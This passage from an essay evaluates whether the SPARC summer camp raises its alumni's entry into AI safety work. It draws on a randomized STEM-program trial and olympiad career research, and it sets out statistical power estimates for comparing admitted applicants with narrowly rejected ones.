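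SPARC does not appear in the table. The lowest entries have five mentions, so probably four or fewer people named it. With numbers this small, the gap between SPARC and ESPR could easily be due to chance. Bergal also warns that the team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that run such programs, and that the answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. SPARC's first students had finished high school long before 2020.

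### Evidence from other programs and from olympiads

A randomized trial gives better evidence that a short program can change what teenagers do. In *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline*, Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2024) studied three STEM summer programs at an elite technical university in the northeastern United States. The programs served high-achieving students, particularly from groups underrepresented in STEM. One lasted six weeks, another lasted a week, and the third ran mostly online for six months. From 2014 to 2016, a partly random draw decided which suitable applicants got a place in one of the programs. J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, puts the sample at 2,084 students in its summary, *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*.

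Within six years of finishing high school, 52% of applicants who got no place had earned a STEM degree, compared with 64% of those offered a place in either the one-week or the six-week program. The online program's 55% was too close to 52% to rule out chance. One week on campus, which is shorter than SPARC, was enough to lead about one in eight students to earn a STEM degree they would not otherwise have earned.

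The trial also shows that a list of successful alumni can greatly overstate a program's effect. Of the students in the one-week program, 64% earned STEM degrees, but roughly four-fifths of that number would have done so without it. Cohodes and colleagues warn that selection bias may account for much of the effect found in earlier, non-randomized studies of such programs.

The 12-point gain does not transfer to SPARC, though. Cohodes and colleagues conclude that the programs worked mainly by teaching students about college applications and encouraging them to apply to more selective colleges, where students are more likely to graduate. Most olympiad contestants probably know about those colleges already, and most would take a technical degree in any case. The finding is most relevant to a smaller part of SPARC's work, helping international and lower-income alumni with applications. The trial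 did not measure anything like persuading a mathematician to work on AI safety.

Research on olympiad contestants helps show what such students do without a camp. Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) traced the careers of International Mathematical Olympiad contestants and found that those with higher scores went on to produce much more cutting-edge mathematics. One possible reason is that early success brings opportunities, which can be tested by comparing contestants just above and just below the score for a medal. These contestants are almost equally good, so if the medal itself mattered, those who won one should do noticeably better afterwards. The researchers concluded that the pattern reflected underlying talent.

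Agarwal, Gaulé and Jiang found that medalists at the international science olympiads, who number only about 1,000 a year, go on to win 10% of the world's most prestigious science prizes. They win these prizes at 20 times the rate of graduates of top universities. SPARC's intake is broader, since only about a tenth of its 2026 students had been to the mathematics olympiad. But SPARC selects from near the top of the same contests, so some of its alumni will become notable researchers whatever happens at the camp.

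*Invisible Geniuses*, by Agarwal and Gaulé, found that olympiad contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich ones. Circumstances therefore make a large difference even to people this able, which leaves room for a program to help. But the effects of 12 days in California may not last for decades, as those of growing up in a poor country do.

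Neither line of research covers the choice between AI safety and other work. The closest thing to a baseline for AI careers is a tally by the blogger xquant, *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*, in which OpenAI was already among the medalists' top four employers and by far the youngest company of the four. Gold medalists are a more select group than SPARC's students, and the tally does not separate safety work from other work. Still, it suggests that it is unsurprising for this kind of teenager to end up at a frontier lab, with or without the camp.

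### Comparing admitted students with near misses

The reasoning about medals could apply to SPARC too. Applicants the camp barely admitted should closely resemble those it barely rejected, in both talent and interest in AI. If the admitted group later entered AI safety more often, the camp would be the most likely reason. This comparison would require SPARC's old ratings of applicants, and someone would have to find out, with both groups' consent, what they are doing now.

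The main obstacle to comparing admitted students with those narrowly rejected is that SPARC's cohorts are small. Most students from the ten summers between 2012 and 2021 have had time to start careers. Taking the last ten students admitted and the first ten rejected in each of those years would give 100 people per group. If 4% of the rejected group entered AI safety, and the admitted group did so at the invented example's rate of 30 in 450, the result would be four people against about seven. Even if SPARC had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about four times in ten. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,100 people in each group, more than twice the total number of places SPARC has ever had. Even if the camp tripled the rate to 12%, a study with 100 people in each group would detect the effect only about half the time.

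The groups might not be cleanly comparable either. In 2012 the organizers filled most of the top places by inviting people they wanted, so that year may have few near misses. Later, SPARC chose students through written answers and interviews, which don't produce a sharp cutoff as a medal score does. Some rejected applicants probably attended ESPR or a similar program, which would make SPARC's effect look smaller than it is. The comparison would also measure only the effect on borderline applicants, who may gain more or less from the camp than its strongest students.

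More common outcomes would be easier to study. SPARC could ask both groups whether they had taken a course in AI safety, applied to a research program in the field, or seriously considered working in it. If half of the admitted group had done so, compared with 30% of the near misses, 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The comparison would test whether the camp changes what students explore, but not whether they stay in the field.

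SPARC could fill its last few places each year by lottery, as the university did on a larger scale. This would remove the doubts about whether the groups were alike, but it would produce only a handful of comparisons each summer, and the first of those students would not have settled careers until the mid-2030s.
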